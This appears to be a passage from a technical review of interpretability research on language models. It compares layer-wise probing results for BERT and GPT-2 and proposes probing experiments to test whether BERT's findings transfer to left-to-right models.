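A score of 0 means no improvement over the random model, and 1 means perfect classification. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 couldn't solve the problem at all, and neither task's score was above 0.26. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.77 to 0.94 for the first task and 0.88 to 0.98 for the second. The first task's score was already high in the initial layers, but the second task's score became high only at layer 10 of 12.

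So GPT-2 can narrow the candidates early and select the answer late, which is broadly compatible with BERT's last two phases. But the input contained only numbers, and k was fixed for each model, so there was no question to match with a text. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about topical clusters or linked entities.

Hou and colleagues also tested LLaMA 7B on two tasks with sentences. In ProofWriter, the model decides whether a claim follows from a set of facts and rules, and in ARC, it answers multiple-choice science questions. On both tasks, the score for identifying useful statements levelled off by layer 2, while the score for placing them in the right reasoning step kept rising until the middle layers. In BERT, by contrast, probes identified supporting facts best in the last layers.

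This contrast is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. Attention weights show where a layer gets information from, but it may take several more layers before the result is easy to read from a hidden state. The score for each layer also included the attention of all layers below it, which favours early plateaus. Hou and colleagues had also removed 13 or 15 of LLaMA's 32 layers as unnecessary for the tasks, so the depths refer to a shortened model.

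Attention was also a poor predictor of the model's accuracy. On ProofWriter, the score for useful statements fell from 0.45 with 4 statements to 0.09 with 24, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. On ARC, the score was about 0.97, yet the model answered only 56% of the questions correctly. On ProofWriter, accuracy correlated more strongly with the score for reasoning steps (0.71) than with the score for useful statements (0.27).

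### Four stages without a question

GPT-2 may go through four stages of a different kind whenever it predicts the next token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed these stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* after deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia. They measured how much the predictions changed on a million tokens of general text. They also examined Microsoft's Phi models.

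| Proposed stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine nearby tokens into words and names | early layers attend most to the previous five tokens, and deleting the first layer ruins the predictions |
| Feature engineering | build up information about the context | intermediate states still give a poor prediction of the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | turn this information into candidates for the next token | neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
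| Residual sharpening | remove unsuitable candidates and adjust confidence | neurons that suppress particular tokens are most common in the final layers |

The models were robust to deleting or swapping layers other than the first and last, keeping 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. To see how a prediction develops, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the states after every layer. The intermediate predictions moved towards the final one slowly in the first half of the model and much faster in the second.

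Both accounts have four parts, but this is a coincidence. Detokenization joins neighbouring pieces of text, while BERT's first phase groups words by topic wherever they occur. Feature engineering could include linking entities, as BERT's second phase does, though Lad and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies for what the layers build at this stage. BERT's third phase, which matches a question with facts, has no counterpart in their account. Their last two stages resemble BERT's last phase, which separates out the answer, only if the answer is the next token.

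The evidence for the stages is also uneven. Lad and colleagues call the hypothesis tentative and the boundaries fuzzy, and note that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but largely preserved GPT-2's. More importantly for van Aken and colleagues' claim, a GPT-2 fine-tuned to mark an answer span no longer has to predict the next token, so its upper layers may serve a different function.

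### Two-step questions by layer

Two-step questions resemble the Emily example more closely. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity) and then recall his mother. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of this kind.

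For the first step, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then compared this with a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of cases where the correct description gave the higher value peaked at 71% in the last layer, compared with 50% by chance. When they changed "singer" to another relation, the share peaked at 63%, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

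For the second step, they nudged the state to point more strongly to Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened most often in the second-to-last layer, in 64% of cases. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the evidence for the first step was clearer (78% and 76% with the two comparisons), but the figure for the second step was 61%.

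Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, find a clearer order, in which models identify the bridge entity in early layers and complete the second step in later ones. They suggest that the second step sometimes starts so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the necessary fact. Yang and colleagues' late peak for the first step doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the logit lens detects an entity only if the output layer can decode it, and an early state may represent Stevie Wonder in another form.

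More recent work casts doubt on a fixed order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that GPT-J, an older 28-layer model, answered correctly, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain could be decoded at the question's last token. For two-step questions, the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 7.8 on average and the answer at layer 8.4. For three-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 5.1 on average, well before the two bridge entities at 9.9 and 10.8. At the end of the subject's name, the answer appeared at layer 2.6 on average, which leaves very few layers for three separate steps.

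Such an early answer could come from a shortcut, for example if the subject and the answer often occur in the same texts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested whether 41 models could answer multi-step questions unaided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o solved the most, but only 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the low scores show why a correct answer isn't enough to conclude that the model took the intermediate steps.

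Training can produce a stricter order of steps across layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) probed models on chains such as "the instructor of the teacher of the advisor" of a named person. Only the last token consistently contained information about all four bridge entities. Interventions on the states showed that the models handled the steps in order from lower to higher layers.

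These studies support a version of BERT's second phase, linking entities, in left-to-right models, since a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" becomes linked to an entity. They also provide some evidence about the fourth phase, finding the answer, but the answer forms at the last token rather than becoming separate from the rest of a passage as it does in BERT. They don't test for topical clusters, and they can't test the third phase because the model recalls all the facts from memory. The phase claim is therefore mostly untested for GPT-2, and the reversed order in GPT-J is a reason not to assume that linking entities always comes before finding the answer.

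### What fine-tuning does to BERT

The claim that fine-tuning changes little has been examined more thoroughly, but mainly in BERT. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, ran all eight edge-probing tasks on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on SQuAD. The last column below divides each drop in score by the original model's gain over its layer 0 vectors.

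| Task | F1 before fine-tuning | Change after SQuAD | Share of the gain from context lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −1.52 | 17% |
| Constituents | 84.35 | +0.08 | none |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −2.49 | 16% |
| Entity types | 96.19 | −0.96 | 15% |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −2.90 | 21% |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.84 | 14% |
| Semantic proto-roles | 84.61 | −0.40 | 6% |
| Relation classification | 79.50 | −0.37 | 2% |

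The scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so the changes for entities, coreference and relations are close to noise. These are the three general tasks that van Aken and colleagues used. Dependencies and semantic roles clearly lost more, so the claim is somewhat too strong for linguistic information in general. Still, no task lost much more than a fifth of what context had contributed.

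The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training task. Fine-tuning on MNLI, the inference dataset, lowered the score for constituents by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing raised that score by 4.4 points and lowered the score for relation classification by 2.5.

Merchant and colleagues also compared the similarities among 5,000 tokens' states before and after fine-tuning. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5. Freezing the lower layers during training noticeably reduced performance on SQuAD only when three or fewer layers remained trainable.

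In another experiment, a BERT model cut down to its first five layers before fine-tuning scored about as well on SQuAD as the full model. This bears on the claim that BERT answers questions in phases, because van Aken and colleagues found the matching of questions and facts in layers that the shortened model lacks. Either the phases can fit into five layers, or many SQuAD questions don't require all of them. So if GPT-2 skipped a phase on easy questions, BERT might do the same.

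Fine-tuning changed BERT's states much more on inputs like those in the training task than on random Wikipedia sentences. The standard probing datasets consist of ordinary sentences that are not paired with a question. Stable scores on them show that a fine-tuned model can still process such sentences much as before, but they may underestimate what changes when the model answers a question.

### Losses that depend on the probe

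In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) found larger changes in three bidirectional models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The researchers fine-tuned the models on several tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives the average change in accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points.

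| Model | Fine-tuned on | Probe reads the first token | Probe reads the average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | CoLA | +4.73 | +1.45 |
| RoBERTa | CoLA | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| ALBERT | CoLA | +3.39 | +0.66 |
| BERT | SST-2 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | SST-2 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Changes in layers 0 to 6 were usually much smaller. Fine-tuning on SQuAD also reduced accuracy on tasks about swapped words and semantically odd words, but hardly affected accuracy on a task about clause order.

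The probing gains from fine-tuning on CoLA mostly disappear when the probe uses the average of all token states. During fine-tuning, the output layer used only the first token's state, so training encouraged the model to collect information about the whole sentence there. In RoBERTa, the first token spread its attention more widely in the last three layers after fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. The other tokens may have contained the information before fine-tuning. A GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify text from its last token could show the same apparent improvement at that token.

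All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so fine-tuning changes the weights of every layer equally. Probing accuracy still changed more in the upper layers. Small changes can evidently accumulate as a state passes through the layers. A large difference in GPT-2's top layers would therefore not show that fine-tuning had altered mainly those layers' weights.

### Fine-tuning in left-to-right models

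These results don't establish that GPT-2 keeps its linguistic information after fine-tuning. XLNet's states changed far more than BERT's on MNLI, so BERT's stability doesn't reliably predict that of other models, even ones of similar size. Hou and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can transform GPT-2's attention on a new task, but they didn't test whether entity types or coreference remained readable afterwards.

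Information about the current word could become easier to read in GPT-2's upper layers after fine-tuning on SQuAD, since these layers would no longer be needed to predict the next token. It could also decline, as entity and coreference information did in the last layers of BERT-large after fine-tuning on HotpotQA.

Many current models come in a base version and an instruction-tuned one, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Comparing the two layer by layer is one way to test the fine-tuning claim on left-to-right models. Li and Subramani's 25 models include such pairs, but their probes cover only inflection and word identity. Instruction tuning also usually keeps next-token prediction as the objective, while fine-tuning on SQuAD replaces it with marking an answer span. An instruction-tuned model could therefore preserve information in its upper layers that a SQuAD-tuned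 GPT-2 would lose.

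## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A layer profile shows which layers a probe can read a property from, but two models with identical profiles can still differ in whether they use that property. For example, a probe might read the subject's number equally well from both models, even though one uses it to choose the verb form and the other uses the number of the nearest noun.

A probe can also detect a property that is a by-product of something else the model represents. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a model that only encoded which words were in its input would seem to represent grammar.

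Researchers have tried to get from readable to used information in three ways:

- They remove the property from the hidden states and check whether the model's predictions get worse.
- They alter the property, for example from singular to plural, and check whether the output changes accordingly.
- They compare many models and check whether higher probe scores go with better behaviour on tasks that need the property.

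Comparing models can only reveal a correlation. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to remove or alter that property inside the model and measure the effect on the model's own predictions. Oota and colleagues removed properties but measured how well the model's states after removal predicted brain scans.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed six properties from BERT-base's last hidden states, one at a time:

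1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states.
2. Subtract from every state the part that this classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the remaining states to BERT's output layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.

For a property with two values, the subtraction in step 2 is

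h′ = h − (θ · h / |θ|²) θ

where θ contains the classifier's weights. If h = (2, 1) and θ = (3, 4), then h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Now θ · h′ = 0, so the classifier gives the same answer for every word.

Removing anything from a state can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any removal. All numbers in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

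| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
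| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The results for part of speech are convincing, because removing part-of-speech information does far more damage than removing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the 12-class labels back and retrained the output layer, it recovered to 97%. The evidence for dependency labels is weaker, because removing them took out 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and almost any removal on that scale ruins the predictions.

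Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that a probe finds easily but the model doesn't use at that layer. Removing this information doesn't make word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process it in earlier layers.

They also report that probe accuracy and importance for word prediction are practically uncorrelated across the six properties. This result depends on using raw accuracy, which overstates how well the entity probe does because one label covers 86% of the tokens. If the properties are ranked by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. The correlation falls to about 0.5 after subtracting the drop caused by random removal. Six properties are too few to settle the question, but the table doesn't show that probe scores are unrelated to what the model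 uses.

In this experiment BERT received the words it had to predict, which makes the task close to copying. Elazar and colleagues repeated it with the words hidden, as in most of BERT's training. BERT then predicted 57% to 58% of the words correctly before any information was removed. Removing the 12-class part of speech lowered this to 33%, while removing information at random lowered it to 55%. Removing phrase boundaries now made a difference of about one point. The test for dependency labels failed because the procedure removed all the information in the states.

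The same experiment on GPT-2 would need different labels, because GPT-2's last state for a word is used to predict the next word. Removing the part of speech of "car" from GPT-2's state for "car" would test whether that information helps predict the next word. The closest equivalent to BERT's hidden-word test would be to remove the part of speech of the next word.

### How BERT uses grammatical number

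*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applied the same removal procedure to a task that a model can't solve without information about grammatical number. BERT-base had to fill in the verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", and succeeded if it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". The test sentences came from Wikipedia. If removing a particular encoding of number makes BERT fail, BERT was using that encoding.

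Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for this task, so in this case the model uses the information that the probe finds. The removal tests also showed two things that the probe couldn't.

The probe recovered grammatical number almost perfectly from nouns and verbs at every layer, so its accuracy did not show where the model processes number. Lasri and colleagues removed number at different layers and found that it passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens.

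The interventions showed that BERT uses separate directions for number in nouns and in verbs. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together also succeeded, which on its own suggests that BERT encodes number in the same way for both, but BERT didn't rely on the shared encoding that this probe found.

GPT-2 could have the same flat profile even if information about grammatical number takes a different route through the model. In BERT, this information can pass through any word in the sentence, including words after the verb. In GPT-2, it can only move forwards, and it must reach the token before the verb, where GPT-2 predicts the verb's form.

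### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested whether probe scores predict how well a model handles grammar. Of its 32 models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, 21 were left-to-right (including all four sizes of GPT-2), seven were bidirectional and four were versions of T5. The bidirectional models included BERT's relatives RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, but not BERT itself.

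They trained three probes on about 40,000 parsed sentences. The structural probe measures distances between words in the dependency tree, the second is a variant of it with a more constrained matrix, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted the layer 0 vector from every state. For most models, the structural probe worked best at a layer in the first half of the model.

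The behavioural test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. For models that aren't left-to-right, Agarwal and colleagues computed an equivalent score by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

Probe scores were very weakly related to BLiMP scores. Models that scored ten points higher on the structural probe scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, and structural-probe scores explained about 5% of the differences in BLiMP scores between models. Scores on the probe that predicts which word each word depends on explained none of these differences. None of the three overall results was statistically significant.

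Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to, had a significant relation with a syntactic probe. Even this may be a coincidence, because Agarwal and colleagues' control probe, which learned only similarities in word meaning, explained about 30% of the differences on irregular word forms.

A full tree contains much more than a model needs for one sentence pair, so they also looked at single links. To prefer "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" over the version with "aggravates", a model has to connect the verb with "prints". In three of four difficult sets, for most models, the probe's success on the decisive link matched the model's success on the pair in only 40% to 60% of cases. Unrelated results would match about as often. For example, if the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, independently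 of each other, they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

Whole trees were no better at predicting which individual sentences a model would judge correctly. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for the sentences they judged correctly.

A defender of probing has several good answers:

- Correlation across models isn't a test of use. If all 32 models relied on the same property and it was equally readable in all of them, the correlation would be zero. Agarwal and colleagues point out that they made no interventions.
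- The comparison mixes architectures. The lack of later words may lower a left-to-right model's probe score without affecting its verb choice.
- The models are not 32 independent cases, since many are different sizes from the same family.
- A model may choose the right verb because it tracks the subject's number, without encoding the link as a distance between two states.

These answers defend the claim that models use syntactic information, but they don't justify treating a high structural-probe score as a measure of a model's grammatical ability. The single-link results are hard to dismiss as evidence against that practice because they compare the probe and the model on the same sentences. A lower structural-probe score for GPT-2 than for BERT would be a poor reason, on its own, to expect worse grammar from GPT-2.

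### Information that doesn't reach the output

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, so a model that picks the nearest noun gets the second sentence wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tests seven left-to-right models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, and compares their answers with the results of linear probes and the logit lens.

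Averaged over all sentences, the probe's best score was never below the best logit-lens score, which was never below the model's own. The gap was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which answered 25% of questions about "promise" sentences correctly, while the probe reached 90%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models contain the right information but tend to use a shortcut when they answer.

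The paper's own checks weaken this conclusion for the small and large models. Holding out all sentences with a given verb during training made the probes on the six smaller models do much worse on the "promise" type. These probes had evidently learned which verbs go with which answer, so their high scores don't show that the models had identified who leaves.

The probe on the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, passed that check. The probe scored 100%, while the model itself scored 58% when it had to choose between two paraphrases. But when Lu and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, the same model got 94% to 96% of these sentences right. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how they asked the question. Smaller gaps mean little, because there are only 24 "promise" sentences and the probe score is the best over all layers and several choices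 of token.

The interventions are more relevant to layer profiles. Pushing the hidden states in the direction found by the probe corrected no wrong answers in the small instruction-tuned model. Lu and colleagues then tried activation patching, which replaces a sentence's hidden states at one layer with those from another sentence. They measured how much more often this corrected an answer when the other sentence had the right person in the matching role.

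| Model | Best layer for the probe | Layer where patching helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 18 | 18 to 20 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the information was most readable ten layers below the layer where changing it had the most effect, a gap equal to a quarter of the 14B model's 40 layers. Four models and a few dozen sentences are too few to establish a rule about instruction tuning, but they show that the two layers can be far apart.

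*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracks the gap between readable and effective information during training. It covers six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks are controlled contrasts between answer formats, not tests of grammar.

Probes could decode the target almost perfectly from step 1,000 onward in every model. The models' output took much longer to reflect the target, and in the largest model it did so reliably only at the last checkpoint. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect relative to random directions of the same length in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It hurt performance in four early cases and helped in one, but the improvement didn't last to the next checkpoint.

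The gap between reading and steering seems real for these tasks, but the claim that information becomes readable before it has effects is less certain. A probe that succeeds after 1,000 steps may only be picking up something obvious in the prompt, and a comparison with untrained models would help rule this out. The test was also least sensitive in the two largest models, where its noise level was higher than the largest effect Xun measured in any model. His planned tests of when steering starts to work were inconclusive, and a smaller replication on OLMo 2 gave only weak support.

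Failed steering is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property. A probe needs only one direction that separates the labels, and the model may use a different one. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, patching worked where steering failed because patching replaces the whole state. Lasri and colleagues also avoided relying on a single direction by removing every direction from which the property could be read.

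### How much of a state a property accounts for

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual procedure. Their "encoding probe" predicts the hidden state from linguistic features. They then leave out one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction gets:

contribution = unexplained variance without the group − unexplained variance with all features

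This controls for overlapping features. If part of speech were readable only because the state encodes the word, leaving out part of speech would make no difference as long as the word features remained.

For BERT, the features were context-free word vectors and a syntactic group that included part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree. Leaving out either group worsened the prediction at every layer, though word vectors mattered more. Results were similar for RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type. Syntactic information in these models therefore doesn't seem to be purely a by-product of word identity.

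However, the syntactic group also included the word's position and the sentence length. BERT adds a position code to every token, so part of the group's contribution may have nothing to do with grammar.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to a speech model they had fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but features describing those sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the layers' states. A probe can therefore read a property from a tiny part of a state. The model may still use that property, because a small component can affect the output, and Shen and colleagues note that their method can't establish causes.

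The experiments didn't include a left-to-right text model. On GPT-2, the result would mostly reflect the one direction that dominates the hidden states in the middle layers, unless the experimenter excluded the first token and standardised the states.

### What a test of use adds to the five claims

None of these studies applied the same removal test to both BERT and GPT-2, so it is unclear whether the two models use the same information, even where their probing results agree.

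The presence claim is only that a property can be decoded, so it doesn't need such a test. It would still be true, but not very interesting, if removing information about grammatical number ruined BERT's choice of verb forms and left GPT-2's unchanged.

For the order claim, removing each property at each layer would show how deep into the model later processing still depends on it. The order in which the model stops depending on properties could differ from the order found by probing, especially for properties like number that probes can read at every layer. The place claim also requires separating what probes can read from what the model uses. GPT-2 and BERT could have their best probe scores at the same relative depth but use the information at different depths, as the base and instruction-tuned Qwen3 models seem to.

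Testing whether the model uses the information matters most for the phase claim, because the phases are supposed to describe how a model reaches its answer. In the bAbI example, an experimenter could replace the state for "wolf" in "Emily is a wolf" with the state for "sheep" from a matching passage. If the model uses that fact, its answer should change from "cats" to "wolves". Unlike clusters in a plot, the layer at which the replacement stops working would show when the information has moved to other tokens.

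Even if fine-tuning leaves every probe score unchanged, the model's output could start to depend on different information, or on the same information at a different layer. Stable scores therefore support the fine-tuning claim as van Aken and colleagues meant it, but not the stronger claim that the fine-tuned model still works the same way.

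## Probing tasks that would confirm or refute the transfer

An experimenter could test all five claims with existing models and mostly existing data. The study needs BERT-base and GPT-2 small because van Aken and colleagues' claim is about models of those types. It also needs the 150-million-parameter pair from the Ettin suite because those two models differ only in attention mask and objective. BERT-large is useful for comparison. If GPT-2 differs from BERT-base no more than BERT-large does, the difference between GPT-2 and BERT-base needs little explanation.

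In the table, "compression" means the gain in compression over layer 0. It's best to settle the last column before running any probes, because with this many layers, tasks and measures, some combination will support almost any conclusion.

| Claim | Tasks and datasets | Models | Token to read | Measure | Control | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the eight edge-probing tasks; sentences with binding, negation and ellipsis | BERT-base, GPT-2 small, the Ettin pair | last token of the later marked span, also in a second copy of the sentence | compression at the best layer | random labels; the same model with random weights | For: GPT-2 beats layer 0 and the random model wherever BERT does. Against: BERT succeeds, but GPT-2 fails at every layer and every token that could hold the information |
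| Order | the eight edge-probing tasks and at least four others | the same four | the same | centre of gravity, ranked within each model | equal span lengths | For: syntax comes before meaning in both models in nearly every repeated run. Against: this holds in BERT, but in GPT-2 semantic roles or coreference come as early as syntax |
| Place | the same | the same four and BERT-large | the same | best layer and centre of gravity, as relative depths | BERT with the later words cut off | For: GPT-2 is no further from BERT-base than BERT-large is. Against: the gap is clearly larger |
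| Phase | question type, entities, coreference, relations and supporting facts, with SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI | BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same questions | ends of sentences, the answer, the last token of the input | layer at which each score peaks | the models before fine-tuning; shuffled sentences | For: the peaks come in BERT's sequence. Against: a phase is missing or out of sequence at every suitable token |
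| Fine-tuning | entities, coreference, relations and dependencies | GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning | the same tokens both times | share of the gain from context lost at each layer | several fine-tuning runs | For: losses up to about a fifth. Against: much larger losses across many layers |

The limit of a fifth comes from Merchant and colleagues' results for BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD.

### Question answering with the question first and last

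The first group consists of the five probing tasks that van Aken and colleagues used on BERT. They left the follow-up on other models for later. The entity and coreference tasks use OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, and the relation task uses SemEval 2010 Task 8, a set of English web sentences. The question-type task uses a collection based on TREC-10, a question-answering dataset. For example, a probe should label "Who wrote Hamlet?" as asking for a person.

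The question-answering datasets mark the supporting facts, except for SQuAD. For SQuAD, van Aken and colleagues treated the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact and left out passages with only one sentence. For the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", the supporting fact is the sentence that lists detention among the most common punishments in schools.

Each passage should go through GPT-2 twice, once after the question and once before it. A GPT-2 that marks answer spans can't use a question that comes after the passage, so the experimenter should fine-tune one GPT-2 to write its answers, using a mixture of both orders. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned to mark spans with the question always first, would repeat the original set-up.

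The probe for supporting facts reads the last token of each sentence when the question comes first. When the question comes last, the probe reads the last token of the question and predicts the positions of the relevant sentences. Shuffling the sentences prevents the probe from learning that, say, the first sentence is usually relevant.

The bAbI passage about Emily the wolf also provides a test that the probe should fail. Asking "What is Jessica afraid of?" about the same passage changes the supporting facts. When the question comes last, GPT-2's states for the passage are identical for both questions, so a probe on those states can't get both right. If its score is higher than this allows, the data contain a leak.

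The five tasks provide little evidence about the first and last phases. To test for topical clusters in the first phase, the experimenter could count how many of a token's nearest neighbours at each layer were already its neighbours at layer 0. To look for the answer in the last phase, the experimenter could train one probe to predict the correct animal from the last token of a bAbI input, and another to predict whether a given token in the passage belongs to the answer.

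Only questions that both models answer correctly should count towards the phase claim, because BERT's own phases can disappear when it has little confidence. For HotpotQA, both models should also get the same shortened passages, since GPT-2 accepts longer inputs than BERT. Van Aken and colleagues used BERT-large for HotpotQA, so GPT-2 medium, which also has 24 layers, is a better match than GPT-2 small.

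### Eight edge-probing tasks with balanced lengths

The second group of tasks is the complete edge-probing suite, run on BERT, GPT-2 and the Ettin pair. Tenney and colleagues took dependencies from the English Web Treebank, proto-roles from SPR1 and relations from SemEval. The other five tasks use OntoNotes. In one item, "He smoked Toronto in the playoffs", GPT-2's state for "Toronto" can't reflect the later word "playoffs", so the experimenter should also repeat the sentence and read the state for "Toronto" in the second copy.

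Slobodkin and colleagues offer a way to balance the lengths without discarding examples. They trained each probe on examples of all lengths, then sorted the test examples into bins such as 3 to 5 tokens. To compare tasks A and B, they gave both the same mix of lengths:

balanced difference = sum over all bins of (share of the bin × (layer for B in that bin − layer for A in that bin))

The shares come from one of the two datasets, and the calculation is worth repeating with the shares from the other. In BERT-base, this adjustment made the difference between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger and the difference between another pair 86% smaller. The same method works with compression because description length is a sum over examples, so the experimenter can split it by bin without training a new probe for each length.

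The Ettin pair helps to explain the result. If BERT and GPT-2 have different profiles but the Ettin models agree, the likely causes are the training text, the tokeniser or the placement of normalisation. If both pairs differ in the same direction, the mask or the objective is the better explanation. If BERT and GPT-2 agree but the Ettin models differ, the older pair's agreement could be an accident, with several differences cancelling out.

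The Ettin models of this size have 22 layers and BERT-base has 12, so a difference of one layer in BERT-base equals nearly two layers in Ettin in relative depth. Weller and colleagues also gave their two largest sizes 28 layers each but different widths. Comparing those two would show whether wider hidden states alone can shift a layer-wise probing profile.

### Tasks suited to left-to-right models

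A failure on a task in the second group could simply mean that GPT-2 hadn't received the words needed to determine the label. The tasks in the third group avoid this problem by using labels that depend only on the words so far, and ambiguous words that an experimenter can test with and without the context that resolves the ambiguity.

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) trained probes on GPT-2 to predict a parser's next action. The parser goes through the sentence word by word and keeps a stack of unfinished pieces. At each point it can make the top piece depend on the one below it, do the reverse, or move on to the next word. In "the dog bit the vet", for example, it links "the" to "dog" before moving on to "bit". The probe receives GPT-2's states for the top two pieces and chooses one of the three actions.

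A good test item is "Even though the band left the party …", where "the party" may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". When Eisape and colleagues applied the structural probe, the tree first linked "party" to "left". The state for "went" then lay between the states for those two words, so the link disappeared from the tree even though the earlier states had not changed.

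These probes were trained on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed English. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) has since trained one of them on each layer of Pythia-70m, so probing GPT-2 small would need no new method. BERT would have to be run again on the sentence so far after every word, and the probe would read its states from the run that ends at the current word. This matters because later words change BERT's states for earlier ones, especially when they force a new interpretation (*When Only Time Will Tell*, 2024).

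The second task in this group tests whether the model still encodes the subject's number when it reaches the verb. *Language acquisition* (2023) describes suitable sentences from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One set has 2,400 pairs with a second noun between subject and verb, and four sets of nested clauses have 4,096 pairs each. In "The teacher behind the gates waves", for example, the probe would predict "singular" from the states of "teacher", "behind", "the" and "gates" in turn.

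The sentences need all four combinations of singular and plural nouns in equal numbers, so that the number of "gates" does not predict the number of "teacher". BERT's input must leave out the verb, because its state for "gates" could otherwise pick up the subject's number from "waves". If GPT-2's score falls to chance at "gates", the model has either lost the subject's number or stored it elsewhere, for example at "teacher", where later tokens can still attend to it. Removing the subject's number from each state in turn would help distinguish these two possibilities.

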